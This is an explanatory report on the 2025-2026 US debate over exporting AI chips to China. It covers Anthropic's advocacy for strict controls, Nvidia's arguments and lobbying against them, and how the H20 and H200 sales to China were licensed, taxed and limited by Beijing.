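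Amodei took this further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers spent it on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. An American lead of the size Anthropic wants would allow roughly that much delay without letting China overtake the United States.

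Chip controls cannot make developers use the time that way, though. American developers also compete with one another, and any of them could use the lead to build more powerful systems sooner. Amodei responded by proposing limits on American companies as well. In the September essay, he asked developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation to slow development. The safety case for chip controls therefore depends partly on domestic rules that do not yet exist.

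It also depends on how China reacts. Amodei wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety while denying it chips, and Chinese critics consider those aims incompatible. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the Chinese commerce ministry called the September essay proof of a pursuit of "technological hegemony". Anthropic believes a large lead would give the United States leverage to obtain cooperation, but *2028* gives no example of this happening. In November, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Some cooperation is evidently possible while controls remain, but the administration had also eased its policy on H200 sales that year, so the hotline is weak evidence of how stricter controls would affect cooperation.

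### What it asked for in 2025

Anthropic sent its first detailed proposals for the administration's AI Action Plan to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on March 6, 2025. It asked the government to require export licenses for the H20 chip. Anthropic said the chip's strength at generating text was increasingly important because developers were improving their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training reinforces the successful ones.

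China was also a large market for H20s. In April 2025, Anthropic cited reports that Nvidia had shipped a million to China in 2024 and that Chinese companies had since ordered 1.3 million more. Measured by TPP, those 2.3 million chips equal about 344,000 H100s, though TPP understates their value for generating text. Amodei's goal of keeping millions of chips from China was hard to reach while H20s could still be legally exported there. The administration imposed a license requirement on the H20 that month, which Anthropic applauded.

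The other requests concerned the diffusion rule, and the company repeated them with some changes in its April 29 comments on the rule. It wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before they could host data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. These countries would have to align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. Under the April version, they would also have to address remote access by China.

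In April, Anthropic also presented the agreements as a way for countries to get more chips. Under this proposal, a Tier 2 country with secure data centers and good controls of its own could move to a better tier. This was potentially more generous than the published rule, under which an agreement could at most double a country's cap. It also partly addressed the complaints of countries that resented being in Tier 2, while keeping the leverage the caps provided.

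Anthropic also wanted to lower the license-free allowance, which let each Tier 2 buyer import about 1,700 H100s a year. Those chips cost roughly $40 million and did not count toward the country's cap. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary of its comments, the company warned that smugglers could make several purchases just below the limit. Because the limit applied to each buyer's total for the year, they would have needed several companies, but shell companies are easy to set up. Thirty of them could have bought 51,000 H100s, more than the country's cap for licensed chips. Anthropic did not suggest a new limit, leaving that decision to the agencies on the government's End-User Review Committee.

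Finally, Anthropic asked for more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security to enforce the controls and, in April, for more analysts and monitoring. Its comments described smuggling cases in some detail, and Nvidia publicly ridiculed one passage. Anthropic also urged the administration not to pause the rule during any revision, because Chinese companies were stockpiling chips ahead of the May 15 compliance date. The administration abandoned the rule two weeks after that request.

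One argument in the comments had little to do with China. Anthropic wrote that there were too few chips and too little electrical equipment to build large data centers both at home and abroad in the near term. Without caps, it expected cheap energy and foreign subsidies to draw construction overseas, as had happened with solar panels and batteries. This argument is stronger as industrial policy than as security policy, because a well-guarded data center in Poland does not help China. Caps would also have left American developers, including Anthropic, with less foreign competition for scarce chips.

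The company has since moved away from this position. Its paper *2028* endorses the Trump administration's efforts to promote exports of American AI hardware and models, so that Chinese suppliers do not win those export markets. Microsoft and Oracle had made a similar argument against the diffusion rule.

### Public statements since 2025

Anthropic kept pushing for export controls on China after the rule was gone. Clark (2025), another of its co-founders, asked a House committee that June to strengthen them. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, the company welcomed much of the administration's plan but called strict export controls a crucial next step. It also supported the GAIN AI Act, the bill that would make chipmakers serve American buyers first.

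In December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, told a Senate foreign relations subcommittee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). He said the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough, although he had served on its National Security Council. He also cited Anthropic's ban on customers with majority Chinese ownership.

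Amodei made his best-known remarks at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 20, 2026, as the administration was opening the way for H200 sales to China. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026), he compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He also rejected the idea that the United States should sell chips to bind China into American supply chains. Analytics India Magazine reported him saying that this approach might make sense for telecommunications equipment, but that AI is too powerful for it. The nuclear comparison is loose, because an H200 also has many harmless uses, but it shows why commercial arguments don't persuade him. Market share is a poor reason to sell the chips if AI will be as dangerous as he expects.

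On June 12, 2026, Anthropic itself became a target of export controls. The Commerce Department sent it a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The department lifted the restriction nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to additional safeguards.

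The experience did not change Anthropic's position on chips. In May it had asked the government to close gaps in the controls involving smuggling, foreign data centers and chipmaking equipment. In the September essay, as Stan reported, Amodei urged the government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines for making them, and to act against smuggling and the use of data centers abroad. He had begun to ask for more than chip controls before the June letter. In an essay online by June 10, he listed chip controls and transparency laws among the policies that safety advocates had focused on so far, and wrote that these were "not enough".

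In July, Amodei had to distinguish his position on chips from a dispute over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model, supporters of open models accused Anthropic of pushing the administration to restrict them. On July 27, Amodei denied that his company had lobbied for a ban, according to Chen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*. He objected to selling chips to China, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). A government can restrict the chips a lab trains on without restricting who may download the finished model. But Anthropic had warned in *2028* that users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, so its critics had some reason to suspect it of wanting limits on both chips and open models.

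In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access (Kurland, 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*), which addressed one of Anthropic's main requests. Late that month, Amodei again called for "holding the line on export controls" and said a pause in AI development was infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in early December he said he would support a pause if it included a verifiable freeze in China. He still opposed any delay that only the United States would observe.

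### Lobbying and political spending

Anthropic spent nearly $7 million on lobbying from the start of 2025 to the middle of 2026, or about $1.2 million a quarter, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic最大的风险，是阿莫代伊“德不配位”* (2026), a hostile profile of Amodei on a Chinese news site. That total covers all of the company's lobbying, so the share spent on chip controls is unknown. In August 2025 Anthropic also set up a national security advisory council whose members include a former deputy director of the CIA and the former Republican senator Roy Blunt.

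Its political donations were much larger. In 2026 Anthropic twice gave $20 million to a nonprofit arm of Public First, a group that supports AI safety regulation, and Amodei gave $1 million to its political action committee. These details come from *英伟达听证会背后，Anthropic派系的五年围猎* (Sleepy, 2026), a Chinese column that portrays Anthropic as the center of a campaign against Nvidia. Public First's Republican affiliate spent more than $260,000 to support Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who had presided over Chhabra's hearing and sponsored a bill to lock in the chip controls.

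Sleepy also reports that Amodei met Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee on February 10, 2026, and then Elizabeth Warren separately. Warren afterward announced a chip bill with the Republican Jim Banks, and Anthropic made its first gift to Public First two days after the meetings. The meetings show that Anthropic had access to senators of both parties. Sleepy treats the sequence as evidence of a coordinated effort, but timing alone cannot show that Anthropic's money or meetings produced the bill. Warren described it as a reworking of the GAIN AI Act, which Congress had already debated, and Public First campaigns on AI regulation in general.

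## How has Nvidia argued and lobbied against the controls?

Nvidia shares Anthropic's goal of an American lead in AI but wants to secure it by selling chips abroad. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee in written testimony in December 2026 that the country is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Anthropic thinks Nvidia chips make Chinese labs stronger competitors, but Nvidia sees those labs as customers it would otherwise lose to Huawei.

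### Dependence on American chips and software

Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software platform the company introduced in 2006. They have since written a huge amount of code for it, including libraries for most common tasks in AI. A lab that moves to Huawei's chips has to replace some of that code, adjust the rest and find the kinds of bugs that CUDA's users fixed years ago.

Nvidia argues that Chinese labs that stay on its chips keep adding to this body of work, and that any open models they publish run best on American hardware wherever people use them. It argues that labs that lose access to its chips do the same work for Huawei instead. On Nvidia's earnings call of May 28, 2025, Huang said that China already had AI, and that the question was whether one of the world's largest AI markets would run on American platforms.

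Washington gains leverage from China's dependence on Nvidia's chips only if it is prepared to cut them off, which is the policy Nvidia opposes. Switching to other chips is expensive, but a lab can train a model on Nvidia's chips, keep the weights and move to Huawei's later. It can then keep benefiting from Nvidia's chips after it has stopped depending on them.

The H20 offers a rough test of Nvidia's claim that sales delay Chinese companies' switch to Huawei's chips. Chinese companies could buy the H20 throughout 2024, then lost access for some months in 2025. Nvidia is right if their engineers began serious work on Huawei's chips only after the cutoff, but if they had already been doing that work at the same pace, the sales did little to delay the switch.

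### A protected market for Huawei

In May 2025, at the Computex trade show in Taiwan, Huang called the export controls a failure. He said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He was still making this case in remarks prepared for two House committees on December 1, 2026, and quoted in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He said "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G" and argued that restrictions could leave Huawei with a protected home market in which to expand its scale, technology and standards.

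A chipmaker spends a great deal on a new design before it sells the first chip. If it has guaranteed customers, it can pay for the next design, learn from the faults those customers find, and later sell abroad at a low price. The controls give Huawei such customers, whom it would otherwise have to win from a supplier with better chips.

The main objection to Nvidia's argument is that Huawei's sales are limited by factory capacity rather than demand. If Huawei already sells every chip that Chinese factories can make, Nvidia's absence lets it charge more but not sell more. That holds for a few years at most, since higher profits can pay for new factories. Unsold Huawei chips would support Nvidia's argument by showing that demand was the limit, while long waiting lists would weaken it.

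Beijing can also protect Huawei by limiting purchases of American chips, even when Washington allows the sales. Nvidia disclosed that Chinese restrictions had left it unable to sell all the H200s its American licenses covered, according to EconoTimes, and it took a $0.4 billion charge on the chip in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year. Nvidia could reply that Beijing turned against American chips because Washington had shown it might cut them off at any time. That would be hard to test unless the United States promised to allow sales for several years and China then chose whether to buy.

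The comparison with 5G is weaker than it sounds, because the United States had lost most of its network equipment industry before 5G existed, for reasons other than export controls. Huawei's main rivals in 5G network equipment were Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung, none of them American.

### Money for American research

Nvidia also argues that Chinese sales pay for American engineers. On the May 2025 earnings call, Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion and said it was "effectively closed to US industry". Fortune reported in January 2025 that 17% of Nvidia's revenue came from China. Revenue that Nvidia loses there can instead fund a Chinese competitor's research.

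But Nvidia could pay for its current research without sales to China. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, it spent $12.9 billion on research and development and made a net profit of $72.9 billion. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, H200 shipments to Chinese customers brought in less than 1% of its data center revenue. A larger market might still justify more research.

How much extra money the sales bring in also depends on whether chips are scarce. If TSMC cannot make enough of them, Nvidia could sell most of its China-bound chips to other buyers, so losing the Chinese sales would hardly change its total revenue. If there is spare capacity, or the chips are older ones that nobody else wants, the Chinese sales add to revenue. Nvidia maintains that its foreign sales do not deprive American customers of chips. Its delivery times would help settle this, because American buyers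 who wait months for an order are competing with Chinese buyers.

Huang testified in 2026 that America should always get the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than any other country. Nvidia had opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have written something close to the first part of that principle into law. When Congress left the bill out of the annual defense act, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a "massive lobbying win" for the company. The two positions are consistent if Nvidia objects only to a legal requirement, but American buyers would then have to rely on the company to put them first voluntarily.

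### The Chinese military

In a CNN interview in July 2025, Huang said Washington did not need to worry about China's military using American chips. He argued that no military wants to rely on equipment an adversary could cut off at any time. He added that China already had plenty of computing power for military purposes.

This argument is plausible for chips inside weapons or command systems, which have to keep working in a war. It is less convincing for training, because a commercial lab can train a model on Nvidia's chips and supply it to the military, which can then run it on Chinese chips. Anthropic's evidence on this point concerned the military's purchases of DeepSeek's models, not of chips.

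In January 2024, Reuters reviewed tender documents and found that Chinese military bodies had bought small batches of Nvidia chips that the United States had banned from export. These purchases contradict the idea that the Chinese military would avoid American chips on principle, though they are too small to prove that it depends on them.

Senator Elizabeth Warren went much further at the December 2026 hearing, accusing Huang of lying about the military risk. She said Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, some of them to "Chinese military companies", according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). That term can be broad. In January 2025 the Pentagon put Tencent, best known for games and messaging, on its own list of such companies, so a sale to a listed company does not prove military use. It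 would be more useful to know which models the Chinese military runs and which chips their developers trained them on.

### Huang's public campaign

Before 2025, Nvidia mostly left this kind of argument to trade associations. After the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Huang began making it himself on earnings calls, at trade shows and on television.

Huang also argued with Amodei in public. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2025, reporters asked Huang about Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. He said Amodei thought AI was so dangerous and expensive that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this, and that he had called for transparency standards for all AI developers, including Anthropic.

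The exchange affected the dispute over chips, though it was about something else. If Anthropic's warnings are a way to keep competitors out of the market, officials can dismiss its export proposals for the same reason. But Huang was attacking Anthropic's motive, and either company can have a selfish reason to say something true.

Nvidia also described supporters of new chip restrictions as "AI doomers" and portrayed their proposals as left-wing paranoia, though Republicans had sponsored some of the main ones. On a podcast that September, Huang said people who proudly called themselves China hawks were wearing a badge of shame. National security specialists resented the tone. Some observers thought a wave of posts by right-wing influencers against a later chip bill looked coordinated, but there is no evidence that Nvidia was involved, according to Transformer's *Not everyone’s happy about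 Jensen Huang’s direct line to Trump*.

In November 2025 Huang told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race. Nvidia soon put out a softer statement in his name, in which China was "nanoseconds behind" and America could still win. Both statements are in some tension with the argument about dependence. Selling chips to China gives Washington little leverage if China is nearly level and can manage without Nvidia, but if China badly needs the chips, withholding them should slow it down. Nvidia's argument is strongest if Chinese labs prefer American chips but could do without them with some difficulty.

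By December 2025 Huang said he supported export controls in general. He objected to weakening the chips sold to China, saying this would drive buyers away without slowing Beijing (The Business Standard, *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*). Nvidia had spent three years designing weakened chips for China, including the A800, H800 and H20. If Chinese buyers would no longer accept them, Nvidia needed permission to sell better ones. Within a week, President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China.

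A year later Huang was far more apologetic. He told the Senate that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". He still wanted the world to build on American chips, but he wrote that the government sets policy and Nvidia's responsibility is to comply. By then both parties were hostile. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, asked whether "supposedly American companies" can handle sensitive technology without perpetual oversight (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

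### Lobbying money

Nvidia had little presence in Washington until recently. It spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as in 2024, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Nvidia's lobbying spending peaked in the third quarter of 2025 at $1.9 million, more than in the first half of the year, according to Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying filings. It fell to $1.46 million in the fourth quarter. Quiver Quantitative, which publishes data from the same filings, lists that quarter's subjects as including a chip security bill, the annual defense bill and amendments to the export regulations, along with energy, quantum computing and competition policy.

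Even after this increase, Nvidia spent much less than the largest technology companies. The figures below come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, except OpenAI's, which comes from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million |
| Amazon | $17.9 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.1 million |
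| Microsoft | $9.4 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million |

Issue One puts Microsoft's total at $10.1 million, so small differences in the table mean little.

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more on lobbying than Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. The seven largest technology companies together spent $21.25 million that quarter. Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft spent $16.6 million of it, leaving about $4.6 million for Nvidia, Apple and Tesla combined. Anthropic argued the opposite side from Nvidia on chips, but both companies' spending also covered lobbying on other subjects.

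Nvidia also increased its lobbyists from 4 in 2022 to 34 by 2025, according to *Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026), a summary of reporting by CBS News. It had previously relied on smaller outside firms, but in 2025 it hired two of Washington's best-known ones, BGR and Brownstein Hyatt. BGR's team of five had worked for Samsung and Verizon, according to Legis1.

### Tim Teter and the Semiconductor Industry Association

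Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, oversees its government affairs team and is a longtime board member of the Semiconductor Industry Association. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (December 1, 2026) reported that he had helped direct a lobbying effort at the association, worth nearly $10.5 million, to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China.

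The $10.5 million total must either cover a long period or include other money, such as Nvidia's own. The association spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, the most in its history, and at that rate it would need almost six years to spend $10.5 million. It also lobbies on subsidies, taxes and research, so the amount spent lobbying on China sales could be far smaller.

Three people with knowledge of Teter's communications told CBS News that he spoke several times a day to senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Former officials and colleagues called him a "bulldog" who "steamrolled" policymakers. One former official at the association said he had co-opted it to fight stricter controls.

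These accounts are mostly anonymous, and some may come from people who lost arguments to Teter. Other members of the association also sell to China and had their own reasons to want looser rules. Internal records of members objecting to the association's position on China would be much stronger evidence that Teter took it over. Huang did not mention lobbying in his written testimony two days after the report.

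According to a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*, Huang told lawmakers on December 1 that Teter ran export compliance, customer checks and dealings with government agencies. CNN reported that Teter had helped shape the export rules. Teter therefore had the unusual job of both pressing the government for looser rules and making sure that Nvidia obeyed them. A company can do this honestly, but a compliance chief who also leads the lobbying has a reason to interpret unclear rules in the company's favor. Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer.

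### Access to Trump

Huang's access to the president probably mattered more than the lobbying budget. On December 3, 2025, he met Trump and then Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee in private, Fortune (2025) reported. He discussed export rules with Trump and, according to The National (2025), urged the senators to remove a provision from a bill. Brown, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race*, reported that one senator did not consider Huang a source of objective advice on selling technology to China, saying "he's not it".

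Huang declined Warren's invitation to testify in June 2026 and offered committee members a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead, The Next Web reported. Warren then criticized him in a statement from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) for finding time for a private dinner with Republican senators.

At the December hearing Warren listed what she considered the price of this access. She said Huang had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration and another $1 million to dine with him at Mar-a-Lago, and that Nvidia had pledged $25 million toward the White House ballroom. These sums would not appear in Nvidia's lobbying total, and together they are more than five times what the company spent on lobbying in 2025. In return, she said, Huang got a seat on Air Force One to China and Trump's help in regaining his job after he resigned in November 2026. *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc,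 2026) reports that Nvidia's board cited input from the US government when it reinstated him. But the gifts may not have caused the favorable treatment, and Trump had his own reasons to allow chip sales, including revenue and trade talks with China.

The administration was also divided, which made direct access to Trump more valuable. Transformer described a growing conflict in which Huang and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, opposed Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Lutnick leaned somewhat toward Bessent, so Teter's frequent calls to Lutnick do not show that he agreed with Nvidia.

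### AMD's quieter approach

AMD's position is close to Nvidia's. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that she understood the national security case for controls. She also warned that countries unable to get American chips would turn to other suppliers, even suppliers whose products were worse for now. She did not call the controls a failure or attack the people who supported them.

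AMD had less to lose from the controls than Nvidia did. When the government restricted both companies' China chips in April 2025, AMD expected charges of up to $800 million on its MI308, compared with $5.5 billion for Nvidia on the H20. AMD could also benefit from Nvidia's campaign without joining it, because the rules set limits by performance, not manufacturer. The deal that later let Nvidia resume sales in China in exchange for 15% of the revenue also covered AMD.

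Nvidia spent $1.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, while AMD spent $1.5 million, up from $1.1 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). AMD is a much smaller company, so it spent more relative to its sales.

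## How did Nvidia regain permission to sell the H20 and H200 to China?

Nvidia twice won permission to sell restricted AI chips in China. The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 and allowed sales again in July, then approved the much stronger H200 in December. Both times, the administration wanted a share of the revenue, and Beijing held Chinese companies back from buying. By November 2026, when Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China, it had sold far less than Washington would have allowed.

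### The H20 in 2025

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China and the other arms-embargoed countries. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips. It therefore covered the H20's main strength, which the 2023 rule had missed. Officials had told the company they were worried that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

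Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for chips and supplies it could no longer use. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, because Nvidia found other uses for some of the materials. It had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and said the restriction stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion worth.

Huang had dined at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club a few days before the letter. NPR reported on April 9 that the administration had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after that dinner, but the letter imposing the restriction went out the same day.

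Huang met Trump again on July 10, and four days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant it licenses. Officials gave two explanations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, which was close to Nvidia's own argument about dependence. But Lutnick also tied the decision to the deal with China over rare earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" in the trade talks. Nvidia's lobbying may have helped put the H20 on the list of possible concessions, but China also had leverage in the talks.

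Twenty former officials and security specialists asked Lutnick on July 28 to reverse the decision. They included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They argued that the H20 outperformed the H100 at inference, that the Chinese military would benefit, and that the sales would worsen a shortage of chips for American buyers.

### The 15% share

The government issued the licenses only in August, after Huang visited the White House again. Trump told reporters on August 11 that he had asked for 20% of the revenue in return for the licenses and that Huang had talked him down to 15%. Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if "geopolitical" issues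 were resolved. The government's share would have been $300 million to $750 million.

The arrangement had a weak legal basis. The Constitution forbids taxes and duties on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) its licensing powers, bars fees for considering a license application. The administration could have called the payment voluntary, but Trump had described it as his price for allowing the sales. Nvidia was the obvious company to challenge the arrangement in court, but it had little reason to contest terms that let it sell to China.

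Nvidia ended up with almost no H20 revenue to share. China's internet regulator summoned the company on July 31 over alleged security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied, and Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remarks had offended senior leaders in Beijing. A summary of Nvidia's earnings call by VectorShift, an AI software company, put H20 sales at only about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October 2025, so a 15 percent share would be about $7.5 million.

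### The December decision on the H200

Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea on October 30, 2025, and Huang in Washington on December 3. On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. He also complained that the Biden administration had made companies build degraded chips nobody wanted, a complaint Huang had made the week before. The similar wording suggests that Huang influenced at least how Trump justified the decision. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the decision came after both the Xi summit and months of lobbying by Huang.

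The administration publicly gave mostly economic reasons. Trump said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that officials had also judged the security risk low because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance.

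That judgment depends on whether one compares systems or chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips, which together perform about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia's best system at the time linked 72 Blackwell processors and reached about 180,000 trillion. Huawei wins that comparison by using more than five times as many chips, and advanced chips are what China has trouble making. Chip by chip, the H200 is better:

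| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,480 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6.0 |
| *Limit in the January 2026 rule* | *21,000* | *6.5* |
| Nvidia GB200, per processor | 40,000 | 8.0 |

The H200 has 27% more total processing performance (TPP) and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, and almost seven times the TPP of the H20. In September 2025, Huawei announced that its 2026 chips, the Ascend 950 series, would perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 8,000. It did not plan to match the H200 until the end of 2027, with the Ascend 960.

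The number of chips matters even more to the security case. The government eventually licensed 579,868 H200s for Chinese companies, according to *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China* (Mark, 2026), a post on a financial news blog. Their combined TPP equals that of about 736,000 Ascend 910Cs. Kessler had told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The licensed total was also almost 12 times the three-year cap that the AI diffusion rule would have set for a country like Poland or India. Huawei's output would have had to grow very quickly for the H200s to add little to China's computing power.

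Federal prosecutors took a different view of the chips from the White House. On the day of Trump's announcement, the Justice Department made public a case against a network accused of smuggling H100s and H200s to China. A US attorney called these chips "the building blocks of AI superiority".

### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. Its rule opened case-by-case review to chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X falls just under the performance limit, so BIS evidently set that limit to fit AMD's chip as well as Nvidia's. Exporters get this more lenient review only if they certify that they meet the conditions listed in the rule.

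Several of the conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. A chip's total exports to China and Macau, measured by TPP, may be no more than half of its shipments to American customers. The count starts when the chip first went on sale, so the limit is generous for older products. If BIS applied this limit and Nvidia shipped every H200 it had a license for, American customers must have bought at least 1.16 million H200s.

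Other conditions concern the buyer. The chips may not go to military users, weapons programs or companies on the Entity List, and the buyer may not give any of them remote access. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and customer-screening procedures. It must also list any customers that will rent the chips and are located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. The exporter has to rely on the Chinese buyer for most of this information. BIS promised to confirm certifications "routinely", but the rule did not provide for inspections in China.

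One provision seems to conflict with Chinese labs' practice of publishing model weights. Unless BIS agrees, a buyer that rents out computing may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the license application. Alibaba rents out computing and publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the rule would bar it from publishing the weights of a model trained on H200s without BIS's agreement.

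Finally, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm the chips' specifications. Testing can reveal whether a chip is faster than the exporter declared, but not who will use it.

The more lenient policy applied only to buyers in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers in other countries, so ByteDance had a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Beijing than for one in Malaysia. This makes little sense as a way to limit Chinese companies' computing power.

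### How the government could collect 25%

Nvidia could ordinarily ship the H200 to China directly from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. But the more lenient review covered only exports from the United States, and shipments from Taiwan still faced a presumption of denial. The chips also had to enter the United States for testing, and the government could charge a 25% import tariff when they arrived.

The administration created that tariff alongside the export rule, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff applied to chips in the same performance range. The administration exempted chips for American data centers. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the route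 through the United States as a way to collect the money.

The Constitution bans taxes on exports, so a tariff on imports is much easier to defend than the 15% payment was. A challenger could still argue that the tariff was in effect an export tax, since the government had required the chips to pass through the United States and exempted most chips that stayed there. The national security finding is also open to question, because the taxed chips were only in transit.

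Reuters reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. If the 25% tariff applied to the full sale price, the U.S. government received $600 million and Nvidia kept $1.8 billion. Nvidia reported an average gross margin of about 75% that quarter, so the chips would have cost roughly another $600 million to make, leaving the company about $1.2 billion before its other expenses. At the 15% rate for the H20, the government would have received $360 million on the same sales.

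The government may have received much less than $600 million. Customs duty normally applies to the price in the sale that brings the goods into the country. If Nvidia imported the chips itself and declared $600 million, roughly what it had paid its manufacturers, the 25% tariff would have come to $150 million. Importers can also usually reclaim most of a duty when they re-export the goods. The government would therefore receive the quarter of sales that Trump announced only if the tariff applied to Nvidia's sale price and this refund was unavailable.

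### Beijing's limits

Beijing was slow to accept the offer. When BIS released the rule on January 13, David Sacks, Huang's ally in the White House, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to Roy (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*.

Kessler, meanwhile, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By May the government had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Mark reports that the Pentagon had flagged two of the approved buyers for military ties. Such ties would not automatically disqualify them, because the January rule uses the export regulations' definition of a military user.

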